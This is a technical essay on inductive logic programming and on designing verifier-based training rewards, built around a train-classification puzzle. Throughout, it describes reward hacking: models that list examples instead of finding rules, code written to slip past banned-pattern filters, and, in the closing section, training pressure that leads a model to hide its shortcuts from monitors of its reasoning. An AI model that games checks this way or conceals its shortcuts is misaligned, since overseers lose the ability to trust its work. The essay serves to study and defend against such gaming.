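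Zahálka and Železný proposed in 2011 that overfitting depends on how many hypotheses the learner tests, rather than on how complex they are. This agrees with the theorem above, which holds for any code fixed before seeing the data. Even if the code gave the shortest descriptions to very complicated programs, the guarantee would still hold. The theorem supports choosing from a small set of candidates fixed in advance, but it doesn't show that those candidates should be the ones people find simple.

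Earlier experiments were also hard to interpret because the learners didn't always find the best hypothesis by their own measure, so a bad result could be due to the measure or the search. To remove this ambiguity, Hocquette and Cropper extended Popper to find a provably optimal hypothesis for each of seven measures, and ran it without a time limit on more than 1,000 tasks. One measure counted only errors, and another used size to break ties between hypotheses with the same number of errors. Comparing the two isolates the effect of preferring short hypotheses.

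No measure was best everywhere. The MDL cost and a cost that counts only errors did best overall, but MDL did poorly with few positive examples, which is consistent with the crossover calculation. Minimizing size improved accuracy in some domains and reduced it in others.

A reward designer can more easily justify preferring short rules when a program generates the tasks. Muggleton's interpretation treats the code as a description of how a teacher chooses rules, with short codes for the rules the teacher chooses often. The preference is well founded for SLR-Bench because its designer is in effect the teacher and knows that the correct rules have between one and five conditions, whereas nobody has that information for real-world data.

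### What the length depends on

The length of a hypothesis depends on the notation it is written in. *Low Size-Complexity Inductive Logic Programming* describes an entry in a competition to find simple ways of classifying trains. Its learner searched for low-cost decision trees, which then had to be translated into Prolog. The paper reports that the best tree for the first competition had a cost of 18 and the corresponding program had a complexity of 19, a small difference that could still decide a close contest.

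Counting atoms leaves a much larger loophole, because an atom can be any length:

```
eastbound(T) :- member(T, [train0, train1, train2, train3, train4,
                           train5, train6, train7, train8, train9]).
```

Under this rule, a train is eastbound if it is a member of the list in square brackets. The rule has only two atoms, so its MDL cost is 2, and it beats the red-car rule. Counting symbols instead of atoms, as Cigol did, removes this advantage, because Prolog builds a list of ten names from ten nested terms and an empty list, all of which count as symbols.

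| Answer | Atoms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Red-car rule | 3 | 4 |
| Ten separate facts | 10 | 20 |
| Ten names inside one condition | 2 | 23 |

Counting symbols also lowers the number of eastbound trains at which the red-car rule becomes shorter than the list, from four to three, because each fact in the list has two symbols.

Background knowledge also affects a hypothesis's length. If the background already defined "has a red car" as a single predicate, the correct rule would shrink from three atoms to two. The disguised list "eastbound(T) :- special(T)" also has two atoms, so to tell them apart, the measure has to include the ten facts that define "special", which raises the list's length to 12.

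Faults in the data can make the wrong rule the shortest one. Suppose the intended rule is that a train is eastbound if it has a car that is both red and short. This rule takes four atoms. If the records list loads only for eastbound trains, the rule that a train is eastbound if it has a car with a recorded load takes only three, so the learner chooses it instead.

Yang and colleagues found a similar effect in language models that solve a problem by breaking it into parts. Some models could see the whole record of their work, while others saw only the part they were working on. With enough data, both kinds did well on new problems like those in training, but on records only modestly longer, the models that saw everything failed and the others remained accurate. Yang and colleagues attribute the failure to shortcuts, such as copying a number from elsewhere in the record that happened to equal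 the answer throughout training. The correct rule was available to both kinds of model, but a preference for simplicity can select the shortcut if it is shorter. Hiding the rest of the record prevents the model from using such a shortcut.

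## Restricting what a hypothesis may say

A preference for short hypotheses penalizes a list of names, whereas a language bias can rule it out. A language bias also keeps the search small enough to finish. Cropper and Dumančić warn that a weak bias can make the search intractable and a strong one can exclude good solutions. They call this trade-off one of the major problems holding ILP back from wide use.

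### Mode declarations

Progol's users restrict its language with mode declarations, which state what may fill each place in a rule. For the train task, a user could write:

```
modeh(1, eastbound(+train)).
modeb(*, has_car(+train, -car)).
modeb(1, car_color(+car, #color)).
modeb(1, car_length(+car, #length)).
```

The "modeh" line gives the form of a rule's conclusion, and the "modeb" lines give the forms of its conditions. A predicate without a line can't appear at all. Each place has a type, such as train or car, and one of three signs:

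- "+" marks an input. It takes a variable that is already an input of the conclusion or an output of an earlier condition.
- "-" marks an output. It takes a variable, which may be new.
- "#" marks a constant, such as red.

The red-car rule fits these declarations. T is the input of the conclusion, has_car takes T and outputs C, and car_color takes C and the constant red. The fact eastbound(train0) doesn't fit, because the only argument of eastbound must be a variable. The condition has_car(T,car0_1) fails for the same reason, since its second argument must be a variable too. The declarations also exclude the two-atom rule with ten names inside "member", the rule that uses the number in a train's name and the rule "not westbound", because the predicates in their conditions aren't declared. A variable also can't have different types in different conditions, as *Preprocessing in Inductive Logic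 Programming* (2021) explains, so no rule can treat a car as a train.

The number or asterisk at the start of each line is the recall, which limits how many alternative solutions Progol uses when it describes an example. The asterisk for has_car means the description includes every car. With a recall of 1, the description of train7 would include only one car. If that car weren't red, Progol couldn't build the red-car rule from train7.

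These declarations restrict only Progol's search, so its fallback can still add the bare fact eastbound(train7) to the theory. A verifier that enforces the declarations on every answer would reject such facts.

### Limits on length, depth and number of rules

Declarations still permit infinitely many rules, because a rule can have any number of conditions. Progol therefore requires a limit on the number of conditions and also limits the depth of variables. A variable in the conclusion, such as T, has depth 0, and a variable that has_car introduces, such as C, has depth 1. If a car's load were an object with its own shape, a variable for the load would have depth 2. The default depth limit is 3. Muggleton shows that the worst-case size of the search grows exponentially with both limits, so both must be small.

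Neither limit excludes a disjunction over attributes. Each of its ten rules has only three conditions, and no variable in it is deeper than C. A limit on the number of rules does exclude it. Popper's users can set one, and Cropper and Morel give a formula for the effect:

- R = h vᵃ × [C(b vᵃ, 1) + ... + C(b vᵃ, m)]
- number of hypotheses = C(R, 1) + ... + C(R, n)

R is the largest possible number of different rules, and C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y things from x. There are h predicates for the conclusion and b for the conditions, each with at most a arguments. A rule has at most v variables and m conditions, and a hypothesis has at most n rules.

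Suppose the background knowledge has has_car and one predicate for each of the 16 attribute values, such as red(C). Then h is 1, b is 17 and a is 2. With two variables and up to three conditions per rule, R is 209,848.

| Rules allowed | Hypotheses, at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | 209,848 |
| 2 | 22 billion |
| 10 | 4.6 × 10⁴⁶ |

A limit of two rules allows the red-car rule and excludes the ten attribute combinations. It would also exclude a correct hypothesis that needs three rules. In Prolog, a semicolon can join ten alternatives into a single rule, so a verifier enforcing the limit has to count the alternatives.

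### Metarules and learned constraints

A metarule is a template that fixes the shape of a rule and leaves only the predicates open. One common template is P(A,B) :- Q(A,C), R(C,B). Filling it with "last", "reverse" and "head" gives the rule that the last letter of a word is the first letter of the reversed word. For trains, the template P(A) :- Q(A,B), R(B) allows 16 rules about eastbound trains, one for each attribute value. A rule that requires a car to be both red and short needs another template.

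Cropper and Morel say that metarules are a much stronger restriction than mode declarations, and that the main problem with metarules is deciding which ones to supply. In *Learning programs with magic values*, Hocquette and Cropper (2022) gave the metarule system Metagol templates for predicates with one or two arguments. Metagol scored 50%, no better than guessing, on eight game-playing tasks in which many predicates had three or more arguments.

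*Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2017) uses a looser kind of template, which fixes the number of extra variables in a rule and whether the conditions may use predicates the learner defines itself. The paper contrasts this with mode declarations for learning which numbers are even. Those declarations specify the exact predicate a condition must use and where a new variable may appear, so they give the learner part of the answer.

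Popper requires less input from its users. They declare which predicates may appear in conclusions and which in conditions, and every argument must be a variable. They can add constraints on whole hypotheses, for example that two predicates may never occur together, even in different rules. Popper also derives constraints from each hypothesis that fails, as in the last-letter example. If a rule covers no positive example, Popper also drops the larger non-recursive hypotheses that include it, because the rule would only make them longer.

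The learned constraints don't protect against enumeration. Popper derives them from failures, and Cropper and Morel prove that they never remove the shortest hypothesis that fits the examples. A disjunction over attributes that labels all twenty trains correctly hasn't failed, so no learned constraint rules it out. Popper avoids it by trying short hypotheses first and staying within the user's size limits.

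### Rules that need constants

Many correct rules contain a constant that nothing in the task explains, which Hocquette and Cropper call a magic value. Examples are the four in the game Connect Four, the number pi, and "red" in the red-car rule. Banning all constants would exclude these rules, but allowing constants everywhere slows learning. On four train tasks that didn't need constants, Aleph took a few seconds without them and was at least 98% accurate. When any argument could be a constant, it reached the 600-second limit on all four and was 50% accurate.

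Hocquette and Cropper built MagicPopper, an extension of Popper, to find constants without trying every possible one. On the train task, it would work like this:

1. Propose a rule with a placeholder X: "a train is eastbound if it has a car of colour X".
2. Run the rule on the eastbound trains and record the values that X takes, such as red and blue.
3. Put each value into the rule and test the results on all the examples.

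Because the values come from the examples, MagicPopper could handle a background with more than three million constants. It also learned the formula for the area of a disk, with pi accurate to about 0.001.

Users can tell MagicPopper which arguments may hold constants or leave the choice to the system. In a task to recognize lists that contain the number 7, MagicPopper took about one second with this information and ran out of time when any variable could be a constant. Another task, finding the last element of a list, required no constants. MagicPopper's accuracy on it was 85%, compared with 100% for Popper, because MagicPopper sometimes learned rules that were too specific.

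A system that finds constants quickly can also quickly build a long set of rules that each cover one case. In one experiment, the correct hypothesis had one rule for lists whose first element is 1, another for lists whose first element is 2, and so on. MagicPopper learned 50 such rules in about 2 seconds, while Popper took 14 seconds. These rules were correct, but a hypothesis that merely memorized 50 examples would have the same form.

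A predicate can also stand in for a constant. Popper accepts only variables as arguments, so its users supply a predicate for each value, such as red(C). If the background knowledge also contained a predicate true only of train0, a learner could write the list of names without constants.

### Banning names or renaming them

A designer who wants to exclude names can forbid them in the answer or use the isomorphic check. Either way, the designer must decide which constants are names and which are values. In the mode declarations, the designer does this by placing "#" signs. Helff and colleagues did it by renaming only trains and cars.

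If the designer decides wrongly, both methods reject correct rules. Suppose trains from a station called north_yard travel east. If the designer treats stations as objects, the ban makes the correct rule impossible to write, and renaming makes that rule fail.

Otherwise the two methods make different mistakes, because a ban detects whether a name occurs and renaming tests whether the result depends on it.

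| Answer | Ban through mode declarations | Renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Red-car rule | accepts | accepts |
| List of the ten eastbound trains | rejects | rejects |
| Disjunction over car names | rejects | rejects |
| Number in the name is below ten | rejects | rejects if the new names break the pattern |
| Not westbound | rejects | rejects if the verifier hides the labels |
| Ten combinations of attributes | accepts, unless the number of rules has a limit | accepts |
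| Red-car rule plus the fact eastbound(train0) | rejects | accepts |
| More green cars than yellow ones, where that is the correct rule | rejects, unless the declarations allow counting | accepts |

If renaming gives every train a new name, the extra fact eastbound(train0) applies to none of them and does not affect the result. If the designer instead shuffled the old names among the trains, a westbound train could become train0, and the answer would fail.

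The main drawback of a ban is that it limits the vocabulary a hypothesis can use. A verifier that allowed only plain conditions would reject the intended answers to SLR-Bench tasks that involve counting or negation. Renaming works for any rule the verifier can run.

Neither method works well when a train is mislabelled, because the red-car rule then needs an exception that names the train, and both methods reject such exceptions. The model can earn full reward only by finding some description that separates the mislabelled train from the others. A designer who excludes names should therefore also tolerate a few errors.

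Enforcing a ban takes less compute than renaming, because it only requires reading the answer, not running it a second time. A verifier can apply the ban first and rename only for the answers that pass.

### What a richer language costs

Padhi and colleagues measured how much a less restrictive language hurts program synthesis. They ran five tools on 180 problems in six languages, each containing the one before it, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. Each problem was to find a loop invariant, a statement that stays true each time a program repeats a loop and that helps prove the program correct.

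Richer languages let the tools solve some new problems but made them fail on others that they had solved with simpler languages. Adding multiplication by a constant made CVC4 fail on 21 such problems, and adding multiplication of variables made LoopInvGen fail on 10.

The table shows LoopInvGen's results on a single problem. A round is one pass through the counterexample loop.

| Language | What it adds | Time | Rounds |
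|---|---|---|---|
| Equalities | "equals" | no solution | |
| Intervals | "less than" and "greater than" | 0.32 s | 19 |
| Octagons | addition and subtraction | 2.49 s | 57 |
| Polyhedra | multiplication by a constant | 2.48 s | 57 |
| Polynomials | multiplication of variables | 55.3 s | 76 |
| Peano | arbitrary integer arithmetic | 68.0 s | 88 |

The least expressive language could not express a solution. LoopInvGen found the same invariant with the most expressive language as with Polyhedra, but only after 31 more rounds. In the earlier rounds it generated complicated formulas that happened to fit the examples so far, including one with the condition x²y > 1.

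Such overfitting explains only part of the slowdown. Across all the problems, LoopInvGen did worse with the richer language in 65% of comparisons. The number of rounds stayed the same in 67% of those cases, which suggests that the tool was slower mainly because it had more candidates to search. The number of rounds rose in 27% of them, which is the sign of overfitting.

Padhi and colleagues also proved a "no free lunch" theorem. If a language can express enough different functions, then for every learner there is a problem that that learner can't solve with a given number of counterexamples, but that another learner could.

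The proof is a count, which the article-reading example can illustrate. With 16 kinds of article, there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible divisions. A counterexample consists of one kind and its correct label. The number of different sequences of at most three counterexamples is

1 + 16 × 2 + (16 × 15) × 2² + (16 × 15 × 14) × 2³ = 27,873.

The learner's next proposal depends only on the counterexamples it has received, so it can propose at most 27,873 different divisions across all possible runs with up to three counterexamples. If the language can express all 65,536, the learner never proposes at least 37,663 of them in these runs. If one of those is the correct answer, three counterexamples aren't enough for this learner, though a learner that always proposes that division first would need none. When a language can express every division, each learner has some problem for which it needs all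 16 labels, which make up a complete list.

Padhi and colleagues propose running copies of a tool in parallel, each with a different language, and taking the first solution. This reduced failures for all five tools, but six copies use about six times as much computation. They therefore also built a version that works through the languages in a single run, starting with the smaller sets of candidates and never building the same expression twice. It solved 117 of the problems in a 2018 competition in 429 seconds, while the winning tool solved 115 in 2,191 seconds.

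This remedy relies on an oracle that rejects wrong candidates. If the specification consists only of examples, any program that fits them counts as correct, and Padhi and colleagues note that their definition of overfitting doesn't apply. They cite work by Inala and Singh in which gradually widening the language still reduced the number of examples needed to find a general program. A reward designer could start with a narrow language and widen it when every answer fails. But the answers may fail because the model is too weak to find the rule, and with an extensional check, the first answer to pass in the wider language may just list the examples.

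### Format checks for language models

Helff and colleagues asked for a particular form of hypothesis in the prompt, but their coverage test did not check for it, so GPT-5 mini's list of ten facts could pass.

A parser that rejects facts without variables would have caught that answer. It would have missed GPT-5's disjunction over car names, which has a variable in its conclusion and conditions after the ":-" sign. To catch both, the parser has to work like a set of mode declarations:

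1. Split the answer into rules, treating alternatives joined by semicolons as separate rules.
2. Reject any predicate that isn't on the permitted list.
3. Require variables in the places for trains and cars, and permitted values in the places for attributes.
4. Count the rules and their conditions, and reject the answer if either number is too high.

Constrained decoding applies such restrictions as the model writes. Before the model chooses each token, the software assigns zero probability to every token that would break the grammar and rescales the rest. After "has_car(T," the model could write only a variable, and after "car_color(C," only a variable or one of the five colours. The model would never produce a list of names during training, so the update couldn't reinforce one.

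None of these methods helps the model find the rule. If a model as weak on the hard tasks as GPT-5 nano received no reward for its lists, every answer in most groups for those tasks would probably fail, and those groups would provide no training signal. Penalizing explicit lists may also teach a model to disguise them.

Restrictions work best when the language is small enough to list everything that it allows. In a general-purpose language such as Python, designers are more likely to ban particular things, such as the inputs that appear in the tests. For the last-letter task, a verifier could reject any program that contains "machine" or "learning". The following program contains neither:

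```
def last_letter(word):
    return "eg"[len(word) - 7]
```

"Machine" has seven letters and "learning" has eight, so the program picks e for one and g for the other. If the verifier also searched for the expected outputs, the model could calculate them:

```
def last_letter(word):
    return chr(87 + 2 * len(word))
```

Here "chr" turns a code number into a character, and the codes for e and g are 101 and 103. Both tests still pass, although the program never reads any of the word's letters.

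Such rewordings are endless, because every program has infinitely many equivalents. Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no procedure can always tell from a program's text whether it computes the intended function. A filter that always gives an answer must therefore let some wrong programs through or reject some correct ones. Banning more patterns makes enumeration harder to write but can't eliminate it without also excluding correct programs.

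Banning test inputs can also exclude correct programs, since the magic values a program needs may appear in its tests. For example, a program that identifies leap years normally checks whether the year is divisible by 400. If one test uses the year 400, the ban rejects that program.

### Who sets the restrictions

In ILP, the user usually sets the bias, which takes knowledge of the problem. Cropper and Dumančić note that suitable mode declarations can be very difficult to find without that knowledge. In 2022, Hocquette and Cropper knew of no system that could identify a suitable bias automatically.

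Some systems can work out part of these restrictions themselves. Cropper, Gouveia and Cerna (2026), in *Honey, I Shrunk the Hypothesis Space (Through Logical Preprocessing)*, recount that McCreath and Sharma derived mode declarations from background knowledge in 1995, including the types of arguments and whether they should be constants. Cropper et al.'s system, Shrinker, uses the background knowledge to find rules that can't belong to a best hypothesis, whatever the examples are. Even a small language, with eight predicates and at most four literals and four variables per rule, allows at least 3,183,545 possible rules.

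On the train task, Shrinker could remove a rule that requires a car to be both short and long, because no such car exists. It could also remove "a train is eastbound if it has a car", because every train has one. On some tasks, ten seconds of this preparation reduced the learning time from more than ten hours to two seconds, without lowering accuracy.

However, Shrinker can't detect when a rule is just one entry in a list, because it doesn't use the labels. It keeps a rule about long blue cars even if only one eastbound train has such a car, since the rule is neither impossible nor redundant. It also keeps the rule that relies on recorded loads.

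When a program generates the tasks, its designer has already made most of the decisions about what a hypothesis may contain. In *SLR*, the user specifies the language of the tasks, including the predicates and values that a rule may contain, and a parser can enforce that specification. For tasks from other sources, someone has to decide what a correct answer may need to contain before anyone has found one.

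## Building the checks into a training reward and counting the cost

A verifier can run several checks on one answer, but the training update uses a single number, so the designer has to decide how to combine the results. A model can learn different things from two rewards built from the same checks.

### Gates and penalties

A check can act as a gate, so that an answer that fails it gets no reward, or as a penalty, so that failing it takes away only part of the reward. *Magistral* (2025), the company Mistral's report on its first reasoning model, describes a reward that uses both. A response must put its reasoning between two tags and its final result in a prescribed form. Otherwise it gets 0, even if the result is correct. A response that meets these requirements gets 0.1, plus 0.9 if its result is correct. Responses close to the length limit lose up to 0.1.

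A gate for the train task could run four checks, starting with those that need the least computation:

1. Parse the answer, and reject undeclared predicates, names of trains or cars, and too many rules.
2. Run the answer on the given trains.
3. Run it again after renaming the trains and cars.
4. Run it on 44 fresh trains.

The order of the checks affects how much testing is needed, but not which answers pass. If a training step produces 512 answers and one in eight passes the first three checks, only 64 have to be tested on the fresh trains, which takes 2,816 tests. Testing all 512 would take 22,528.

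A gate also compounds the errors of its checks. If each of the four checks wrongly rejects 5% of correct rules, independently of the others, only 81% of correct rules earn the reward.

### The update for eight answers

The group-based update used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero converts each reward into an advantage, which determines how strongly training pushes the probability of that answer up or down:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

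Suppose a model writes eight answers to one train puzzle. One is the red-car rule, three are enumerations and four fail the coverage test. An extensional reward gives 1 to the rule and the enumerations and 0 to the failures. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The table compares this reward with a gate that rejects enumerations and with a penalty that halves their reward.

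| Answer | Number | Advantage, extensional reward | Advantage, gate | Advantage, half reward for enumerations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-car rule | 1 | +1.0 | +2.6 | +2.0 |
| Enumeration | 3 | +1.0 | −0.4 | +0.5 |
| Failure | 4 | −1.0 | −0.4 | −0.9 |

Under the extensional reward, the three enumerations together get three times as much push as the rule. The penalty reduces their total to 1.6, compared with 2.0 for the rule, but training still makes enumerations more likely, and only the gate makes them less likely.

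The rewards differ even more when no answer contains the rule. Suppose the group has three enumerations and five failures. Under the gate, all eight answers earn 0, so the group provides no training signal. Under the extensional reward, each enumeration has an advantage of +1.3. With the penalty, the advantage is also +1.3, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the reward. A reward of 0.01 for an enumeration would have almost the same effect as a reward of 1.

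This makes a mild penalty weakest on the hard tasks, where enumeration is most common. One remedy is to leave out the division. Gupta and Joshi note that a variant called Dr. GRPO does this. *Magistral* subtracts each group's mean but divides by the spread of a larger batch, so small differences within one group stay small.

A designer could also give enumerations a lower reward than failures, for example −0.5. In the group without a rule, each enumeration would then have an advantage of −1.3 and each failure an advantage of +0.8. Training would discourage enumerations, but it would also reinforce whatever the failed answers contain, including malformed rules.

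### When the gate gives no signal

If each answer has a probability p of containing the rule, the probability that no answer in a group of G contains it is (1 − p)^G. When p is 3%, this happens in 78% of groups of eight answers, 61% of groups of sixteen and 14% of groups of sixty-four. Under a gate, the model learns nothing from the computation spent on these groups.

Choosing tasks of the right difficulty reduces the waste. To select problems for *Magistral*, Mistral's researchers had an existing model write 16 solutions to each mathematics problem and removed the problems it never solved or solved too often. They trained a stronger model on the rest, then used it to repeat the selection on the original set. The two rounds reduced 501,000 problems to 38,000.

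On the train task, this selection has to use the gate. An extensional check would count a puzzle as solved even if the model had only listed its trains, so the training set would contain many puzzles whose rules the model can't find, which are the puzzles that most encourage listing.

### Charging for the length of the answer

A simple way to add compression to the reward is to subtract 0.1 for each literal in an answer that passes the coverage test. A list of ten eastbound trains earns 1 − 1.0 = 0, and the three-literal rule earns 0.7. But a correct rule with twelve literals earns −0.2, less than the 0 for a failed answer. If one answer in a group of eight is this long rule and the other seven fail, the long rule gets an advantage of −2.6 and each failed answer gets +0.4. The update then lowers the probability of the correct rule as strongly as the gate raised that of the red-car rule.

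The charge also has to suit the number of trains. With two eastbound trains, the list earns 0.8 and beats the red-car rule. With sixteen, a correct rule of eleven literals earns −0.1. Dividing the answer's length by the length of the list corrects the second problem:

reward = 1 − (literals in the answer) / (eastbound trains)

The eleven-literal rule now gets a reward of 5/16, or 0.31, and the list gets 0 regardless of the number of trains. The red-car rule still gets no more than the list in puzzles with fewer than four eastbound trains, so the designer must turn off the penalty for those puzzles. Both formulas also need a measure that counts the contents of each literal. Otherwise, the two-literal rule with ten names inside "member" gets 0.8 in the ten-train puzzle.

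If a gate already rejects enumerations, the length penalty is less useful, and its side effects matter more. Suppose all eight answers are correct, but four have three literals and the other four have four literals. The shorter rules get a reward of 0.7 and an advantage of +1, while the longer ones get a reward of 0.6 and an advantage of −1. Training then pushes down the slightly longer correct rules as strongly as it pushed down failures under the extensional reward. A generous upper limit on length avoids this because it treats all answers below the limit alike.

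Two recent systems build program length into other kinds of learning. Memery and Subr (2026), in *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces*, had a language model write programs that detect events such as collisions in a physics simulation. They scored each program by adding its fit to the data and its novelty, then subtracting penalties for length and running time. They used the score to select programs, not to train the language model.

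*Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (Baek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to explain the change between two observations as a sequence of operations. For each number of steps k, the method multiplies the remaining error by λ^k, with λ greater than 1, and keeps the k with the lowest product. If λ is 1.2, two steps with an error of 0.10 score 0.144 and three steps with an error of 0.09 score 0.156, so the method chooses the shorter program. An exact fit scores zero at any length because its error is zero. This scoring therefore never ranks a long correct rule below a wrong answer, but on the train task it would also give a complete list of names a perfect score.

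Neither system trains a language model against a verifier, so neither is a controlled test of program length as an RLVR reward. The figures for the train task are only calculations, so a designer who wants to penalize program length should compare training runs with and without the penalty.

### Answer length and reasoning length

A length penalty in RLVR usually applies to the whole response, most of which is reasoning. The penalty in *Magistral* has two settings, the maximum length and the width of a zone just below it. It is zero up to the start of the zone, then rises linearly to 0.1 at the maximum. With a maximum of 16,000 tokens and a zone of 4,000, for example, a response of 14,000 tokens would lose 0.05. The penalty is meant to signal that the response is near the length at which the software cuts it off.

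A penalty on the length of the whole response does almost nothing to discourage enumeration. In Helff and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 nano wrote about 6,200 tokens per puzzle, and a list of ten trains adds perhaps a hundred. The penalty could even favour enumeration, because copying ten names takes little reasoning, while finding a rule may take thousands of tokens. To check for compression, the verifier has to extract the final answer and measure only its length.

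The token limit can distort the reward, because a model that runs out of tokens during a sound search earns the same 0 as one that gives a wrong rule. Gupta and Joshi report that penalizing cut-off responses acts like noise in the reward. Leaving those responses out of the update helped when the limit was short, but not when it was long.

### Paying for "no rule found"

Progol prints "no compression" when its search fails, but under the rewards above, a model that reports failure gets nothing. A small reward, a, for the answer "no rule found" would give it an alternative to guessing or listing. If the model has a probability p of finding the rule, an attempt gets a reward of p on average, so reporting failure has the higher expected reward when p is less than a. With a set to 0.1, the model does better by giving up when its chance of finding the rule is below 10%.

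Dividing by the group's standard deviation breaks this calculation. Suppose one of eight answers gives up by reporting "no rule found", which earns 0.01, and each of the other seven has a 3% chance of containing the rule. An attempt earns three times as much on average as giving up. But all seven attempts fail with probability 0.97^7, or 81%, and giving up then earns the only positive reward in the group and has an advantage of +2.6. When exactly one attempt succeeds, the advantage of giving up is about −0.4. On average, giving up has an advantage of about +2.1 and an attempt has −0.3. Training would therefore teach the model to give up on hard puzzles, which would leave it fewer chances to learn their rules. If the mean is subtracted but the result isn't divided by the standard deviation, giving up has an average advantage of −0.0175, and the incentive again matches the expected rewards.

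The verifier can't check whether the model searched for a rule before answering "no rule found". One way to make that answer meaningful is to include puzzles with the trains' directions shuffled at random. With twenty trains, a rule with a single attribute value almost never fits shuffled directions, so "no rule found" can earn the full reward on these puzzles. When they are mixed with ordinary puzzles, a model loses reward if it always offers a rule or always gives up. The prompt must state a size limit for rules, since a long enough combination of attributes will usually fit even random directions.

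### Correct answers that the verifier rejects

A coverage test accepts a correct rule however the model writes it, but verifiers that compare an answer with a stored one can reject a correct answer because of its format. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, a 2025 case study of mathematical reasoning, found that rule-based verifiers often make this mistake, and that it harms training more as the model improves. Language models used as verifiers were more accurate on fixed sets of answers, but the models being trained learned to write patterns that these verifiers wrongly accepted.

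Gupta and Joshi collect error rates for rule-based and language-model verifiers. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a rule-based verifier rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. An audit of 226,000 rejected answers found that 38.5% were correct. Settings also matter, since four configurations of widely used verifiers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of mathematically identical rewrites of the same reference answers.

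If errors are random, a simple formula gives their effect. Let f be the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts and r the share of correct answers that it rejects. A correct answer then earns 1 − r on average and a wrong one earns f, so the difference that training can use is

J = 1 − f − r.

For the two MATH-500 verifiers, J is 0.90 and 0.50. Learning slows as J falls, stops when J is 0 and reverses when J is negative. False rejections and false acceptances don't do equal harm, even at the same J. In a coding experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, with J = 0.3, models scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 when there were no errors.

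The formula fails for enumerations because they aren't random errors. If 1% of a model's wrong answers are enumerations when training starts, the extensional check has f = 0.01 and J = 0.99, which looks excellent. But the check accepts every complete enumeration, so training can keep raising their share until f is large. A designer who measures f and r only before training will miss this increase.

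False rejections are easier to correct, because the designer can send only the rejected answers to another verifier. According to Gupta and Joshi, TinyV does this with a small language model. It improved accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to the time per step. Its creators didn't report how many wrong answers it let through. For the train task, a person could instead read a sample of the rejected rules to see whether a banned predicate or a size limit is excluding good ones.

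### How accepted errors grow

Moya and colleagues worked out in September 2026 when training raises the share of errors among accepted answers. They assume a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer, and they treat training as a smooth movement of the model's parameters. For correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers, let s_C, s_E and s_R be the directions in which a small change of parameters most increases the log-probability of each group. If q is the share of errors among accepted answers, q grows exactly when

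(s_E − s_C) · (s_C − s_R) + q |s_E − s_C|² > 0.

The product on the left, which Moya and colleagues call leakage, is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour errors over correct answers. On the train task, learning to write valid Prolog could have this effect, because a list of facts is easier to write without mistakes than a rule. The other part comes from rewarding the errors themselves. It is never negative and increases with q, so the share of errors can grow faster as it rises. Negative leakage can still outweigh this second part.

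A growing share of errors among accepted answers doesn't always reduce the number of correct answers, because total acceptance grows too. If a model gives 30% correct answers and 10% accepted errors, the error share q is 25%. When acceptance rises by one point and q stays the same, correct answers rise by 0.75 points. They fall only if q rises by more than about 1.8 points at the same time.

In simulations with a much simpler learner than a language model, the outcome depended on the share of accepted answers that were errors at the start. When that share was 10%, correctness and reward both improved. At 30%, correctness improved and then declined, and at 50% it fell throughout.

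The training record doesn't show which accepted answers are wrong. Moya and colleagues proved that no adjustment based on that record alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. This limit also applies to the common penalty for drifting away from a reference model.

### Correcting the update with audits

An audit supplies the missing information by finding out whether an accepted answer is really correct. Moya and colleagues use audits as follows:

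1. Compute the usual update direction from the verifier's rewards.
2. Audit some of the accepted answers.
3. Find the direction that most reduces the probability of the errors found.
4. Remove the part of this correction that lies along the usual update, so that it neither speeds up nor slows down the growth of acceptance.
5. Multiply the result by a chosen strength and add it to the update.

Step 4 keeps the correction from making correct answers less likely. Every accepted answer is either correct or an error, so if the correction leaves the total probability of accepted answers unchanged, lowering the probability of errors raises the probability of correct answers by the same amount. In the simulations, a correction without this step at first lowered both probabilities.

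The researchers also tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. The model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned the reward. Before the main training, the model learned from a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% copied hints and 40% rejected answers.

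| Training | Correct answers on new prompts |
|---|---|
| Verifier reward alone | 2.2% |
| With audits of every accepted answer | 97.2% |
| With audits of a quarter of accepted answers | 95.2% |

With the verifier reward alone, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers gave nearly the full benefit. But the model made only one kind of error, which it had learned in advance, so the audited errors resembled the unaudited ones. A mixture of enumerations, attribute combinations and faulty shortcuts would probably need more audits. The theory assumes that the audits cover all the accepted errors the model produces.

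If each step has 512 answers and the verifier accepts 40% of them, auditing a quarter of the accepted answers takes about 51 audits per step, or 25,600 over 500 steps. That is too many for a person, but a program with the true rule can do it. For generated train puzzles, an audit could test the answer on fresh trains. If it is practical to test every answer on fresh cases, putting those cases in the gate is simpler.

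The guarantee also assumes that the verifier rejects no correct answers. If it rejects some, those answers may disappear faster than accepted correct answers increase, so total correctness can fall even while accepted errors become rarer.

### Training on the written reasoning

Results that Google published in October 2026 suggest that pressure on a model's written reasoning can teach it to hide its shortcuts. Google analysed an existing training run to estimate the effect of training on the reasoning. Penalizing the sentence "I can't find the rule, so I'll list the trains" to discourage the list could therefore teach a model to omit the sentence and still list the trains.

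The run was small and wasn't part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes these figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Open discussion of shortcuts fell, and terms related to reward hacking appeared 61% less often. Solution features that usually accompany reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks rose in proportion to those features, 100 hacks with 11 unmentioned would have become 126 with 46 unmentioned.

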